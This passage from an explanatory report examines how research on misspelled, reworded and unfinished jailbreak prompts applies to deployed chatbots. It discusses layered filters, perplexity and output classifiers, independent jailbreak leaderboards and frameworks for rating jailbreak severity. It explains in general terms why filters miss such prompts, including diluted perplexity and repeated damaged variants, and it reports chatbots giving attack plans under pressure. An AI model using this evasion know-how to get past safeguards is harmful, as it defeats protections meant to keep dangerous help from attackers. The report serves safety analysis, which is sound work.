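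The premise still holds in practice for misspelled, unfinished or reworded requests. Nobody gives the model an opening that names the subject, so it has to get the subject from the prompt.

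## How far the findings hold for deployed systems

In commercial chatbots, companies place filters before and after the model, and many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. Few of the experiments on odd prompts included filters or this kind of reasoning. The evidence about refusal directions, harm features and attention comes mostly from open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, run without filters. Exceptions include Arditi and colleagues' steering of models with up to 72 billion parameters and Anthropic's tracing of individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers have also tested many commercial models, but mostly by counting harmful answers, which doesn't show why a model gave them.

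### Several programs in a row

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes safeguards in the model, such as safety training, from safeguards in the system around it, such as filters. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. The American think tank CNAS (2026) explains that developers have added classifiers that check inputs, outputs or the model's activations, so a harmful request has to get past several machine learning systems instead of one.

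An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters in May 2026 that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others", according to The Indian Express. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail on the same prompts:

chance of getting through = chance that the model answers × chance that the filter misses a prompt the model answers

Suppose the baking model answers 10% of misspelled requests and a filter misses 10% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of the requests get through, but if the filter misses exactly the requests that the model answers, 10% do and the filter adds no protection. Odd spelling or grammar could cause both failures, because many filters are also language models that read tokens.

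System safeguards protect a model only where a company controls access to it. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without filters, so the results for models tested alone apply most directly to that use.

### Filters for improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks messages whose perplexity, or improbability to a language model, is above some threshold. It easily catches optimized strings because they are so unlike ordinary text.

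A short nonsense string raises the perplexity of a long message less than that of a short one. If 40 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1/20 and ten nonsense tokens each have a probability of 1/10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 69, while the string alone has a perplexity of 10,000. A perplexity filter therefore works better if it also scores short stretches of the message separately.

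Perplexity filters don't catch fluent rewording. "How did people bake sourdough?" is about as probable as "Explain how to bake sourdough", so no threshold can separate the two. An unfinished sentence can also have ordinary perplexity, because the filter scores only the tokens that are there. So can most poems and stories, because they are readable text.

Deliberate misspellings raise perplexity, but so do accidental typos, rare names and languages that were rare in the filter's training data. A threshold strict enough to catch "sour dou gh" would probably block many people who type badly. Meaningless strings are the only one of the five kinds of surface change that a perplexity filter seems likely to catch without many false alarms.

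### Classifiers that read the request

An input classifier checks what a message asks for, but changes that weaken a chat model's refusals can also weaken the classifier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this for past-tense requests with OpenAI's filter, and Geh and colleagues found it for unusual token splits with an earlier version of Llama Guard.

Llama Guard 3 did better on damaged words, flagging about 95% of Li and colleagues' prompts. Even so, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B kept more than a quarter of its original success rate, probably because each request could be tried in up to 200 damaged versions. A filter that misses 5% of versions at random has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20.

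Developers can make a classifier stricter if they accept more false alarms. Anthropic describes making this choice with the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in 2026. The company trained them to distinguish four categories of request, from prohibited uses such as making ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. It then added a "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic says the classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk requests that could serve either attack or defence, but it gives no rate for these false alarms. A wide margin might help against odd prompts, because a request that is hard to interpret doesn't look clearly safe.

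Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people, since nearly all messages to a chatbot are harmless. Suppose one message in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous messages but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. If it flags only 0.1% of the harmless messages, about 91% of its alarms are still false.

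Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and gives each model separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals. A model that refused everything would get the best possible risk score but the worst possible refusal score. Similar tests would be useful for complete chatbots that receive odd prompts, because several attempts to retrain models on damaged or reworded requests mainly made them refuse more requests of all kinds.

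### Classifiers that read the answer

An output classifier checks the model's answer, so the form of the prompt should matter less. A sourdough recipe is recognizable whether the user asked for it with typos, in the past tense or in an unfinished sentence. Output classifiers are therefore the most promising of these filters against prompts that only look broken.

Output classifiers have less of an advantage when a prompt also changes the form of the answer. If the reply is in Base64, for example, the classifier has to decode it first. Output classifiers are also likely to make some of the same mistakes as the automatic judges that researchers use to score jailbreaks, because the two do nearly the same job. And if the chatbot displays each word as the model writes it, the user may already have read the harmful part by the time the classifier reacts.

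Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both prompts and answers. Kumari's *Explained*, a November 2026 newspaper guide to jailbreaks, reports that, by the company's own figures, the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 still worked. These figures cover jailbreaks in general, and the rate for misspelled or reworded requests could be higher or lower.

According to Kumari, OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt the answer. A similar monitor, Zhao and colleagues' harm score, caught nearly all successful optimized suffixes but missed many persuasive rewordings. Such a monitor should work well when the model detects the harm but fails to refuse, and less well when the prompt's odd form keeps the model from detecting the harm.

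### Does reasoning first restore refusal?

A model that reasons in writing can work out what an odd prompt means before it starts its reply. For damaged words, the most direct evidence is Li and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B, in which reasoning cut the number of harmful answers from 11 to 3. The counts and the model are small, but the explanation is plausible. Once the model has spelled a broken word correctly in its reasoning, the word's normal tokens are part of its input, and refusal no longer has to depend on the damaged ones.

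Reasoning seems to be a less reliable defense against reworded requests, because they contain no damaged text to repair. When OpenAI's o1 models answered harmful past-tense requests, their reasoning had often identified the possible harm but then treated the question as historical. They had parsed the words correctly but misclassified the user's intent. These models date from 2024, and newer reasoning models may do better.

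Some of those judgments may also have been reasonable. The research nonprofit FAR.AI points out that many benchmark requests also have harmless uses, and that removing a single word can turn one into a request that any developer would allow. Attacks that reword a request heavily then look more effective than they are. FAR.AI's 2025 test set, *ClearHarm*, therefore contains only requests that are useful for causing harm, which a model should refuse in any wording. Asking reasoning models such questions in each of Klerings and colleagues' eight grammatical forms would show more clearly whether reasoning helps.

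*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* offers only indirect evidence about unfinished sentences. Reasoning might lead a model to refuse, but it might also help the model work out how best to finish the sentence, so the effect of reasoning on these prompts needs to be tested separately.

### Independent tests in 2026

AI companies keep much of their safety test data private, as Gray Swan (2026), an AI testing company, pointed out when it launched a public record of results. The independent tests cover many kinds of jailbreaks, so they measure how well whole systems resist attacks in general, not how they respond to odd spelling or grammar.

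In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI reports testing four leading models under identical conditions. For each model, it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

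| Model | From random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The zeros are good evidence that a deployed system can resist known techniques, but they don't rule out rare successes. If 0.3% of such random combinations worked on a model, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 1,000 tried would fail. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

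The strict standard for a universal jailbreak matters even more for odd prompts. Hughes and colleagues found that a set of typos that had worked once usually failed when they sent the same prompt again. A damaged prompt that occasionally gets an answer to one harmful request would never count as universal, so a model could score zero on a test for universal jailbreaks and still answer some misspelled requests.

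FAR.AI's earlier *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined only the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak made for the previous model worked unchanged. Newer and larger models are therefore not necessarily harder to break.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt, which may be one message or a longer conversation, breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the tracker's November 2026 results for three models. It also shows the chance of at least one break in ten attempts, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

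| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, ten attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 6.2% | 47% |

The real figures for ten attempts would be lower if some requests are much harder than others, and higher if attackers learn from each refusal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

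Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026 in which people tried to break models without knowing which ones they were attacking. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, and they averaged about 133 successes each, so success seems to depend heavily on the attacker's skill or persistence. These attacks test a model much harder than an ordinary user's occasional typo does.

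Gray Swan also does paid work for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says in its launch announcement that it funds the public tests itself and fully controls what it publishes. Nvidia's model came last in the contest, which gives no sign of favouritism.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all 39 responded less safely to jailbreaks than to ordinary prompts. A safety rating based on ordinary prompts therefore overstates how safely a model will respond to jailbreaks.

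Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tried to get plans for attacks from the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available in spring 2026. All four refused at first, but each gave a plan in under 12 hours. The office didn't reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. This result is consistent with FAR.AI's zeros, because the investigators needed only one success per chatbot, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that would work on most requests in an area.

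### Unconfirmed claims

Some reported jailbreaks have not been independently confirmed. In June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had not commented on the details when the Japanese technology site @IT covered the claim in *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak a few weeks later, but this doesn't refute the claim, since a skilled person may succeed where a search through known techniques fails. Still, the claim can't provide a success rate without a count of attempts or an independent check of the answers.

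The description of a 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open models to leading commercial systems. If such transfer is common, research on small models is more relevant to deployed systems than the difference in size suggests. But the description gives no rate, and in Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, transferred strings succeeded anywhere from almost never to most of the time, even among open models of similar size.

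Such claims are hard to settle partly because researchers and companies have few established ways to check them together. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Companies listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how severe its findings are and don't promise to act on them.

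### How serious is a trivial-looking prompt?

In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
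| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Their sum gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can affect the rating.

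Suppose a misspelled prompt makes a chatbot explain a software flaw that every security scanner already detects. The prompt might score 3 for both ease of deployment and ease of discovery, because anyone can make a typo. But it would score 0 for capability gain, so its overall rating would stay at the lowest level. A jailbreak that scores 0 may still be harmful, and developers should handle it under their usual policies and security ratings. If the same typo gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, its simplicity would make the rating more severe.

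Studies of odd prompts rarely measure capability gain, which is how much an answer adds to what a person could already find. If sourdough were a forbidden subject, a complete recipe could get a top StrongREJECT score for being specific and convincing, even if the same recipe were in every cookbook and the capability gain were zero. Some of the full harmful answers in those studies may therefore be of little extra help to a determined person.

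Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon got past the safeguards of a deployed model, Claude Fable 5, with a very short, ordinary-looking prompt. The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. But weaker models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Techzine agreed, but noted that it knew few of the details and that Anthropic had compared only a handful of models.

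After this incident, Anthropic proposed a similar scale, in which scoring stops if a jailbreak provides no capability gain. It illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been rated severe then. Today the same answer would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating of an odd prompt can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the model's safeguards stay the same.

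The Forum's framework is still a draft, open for comments until December 21, 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. It also covers only cyberattacks, so it can't be used to rate a misspelled request about chemical or biological weapons.
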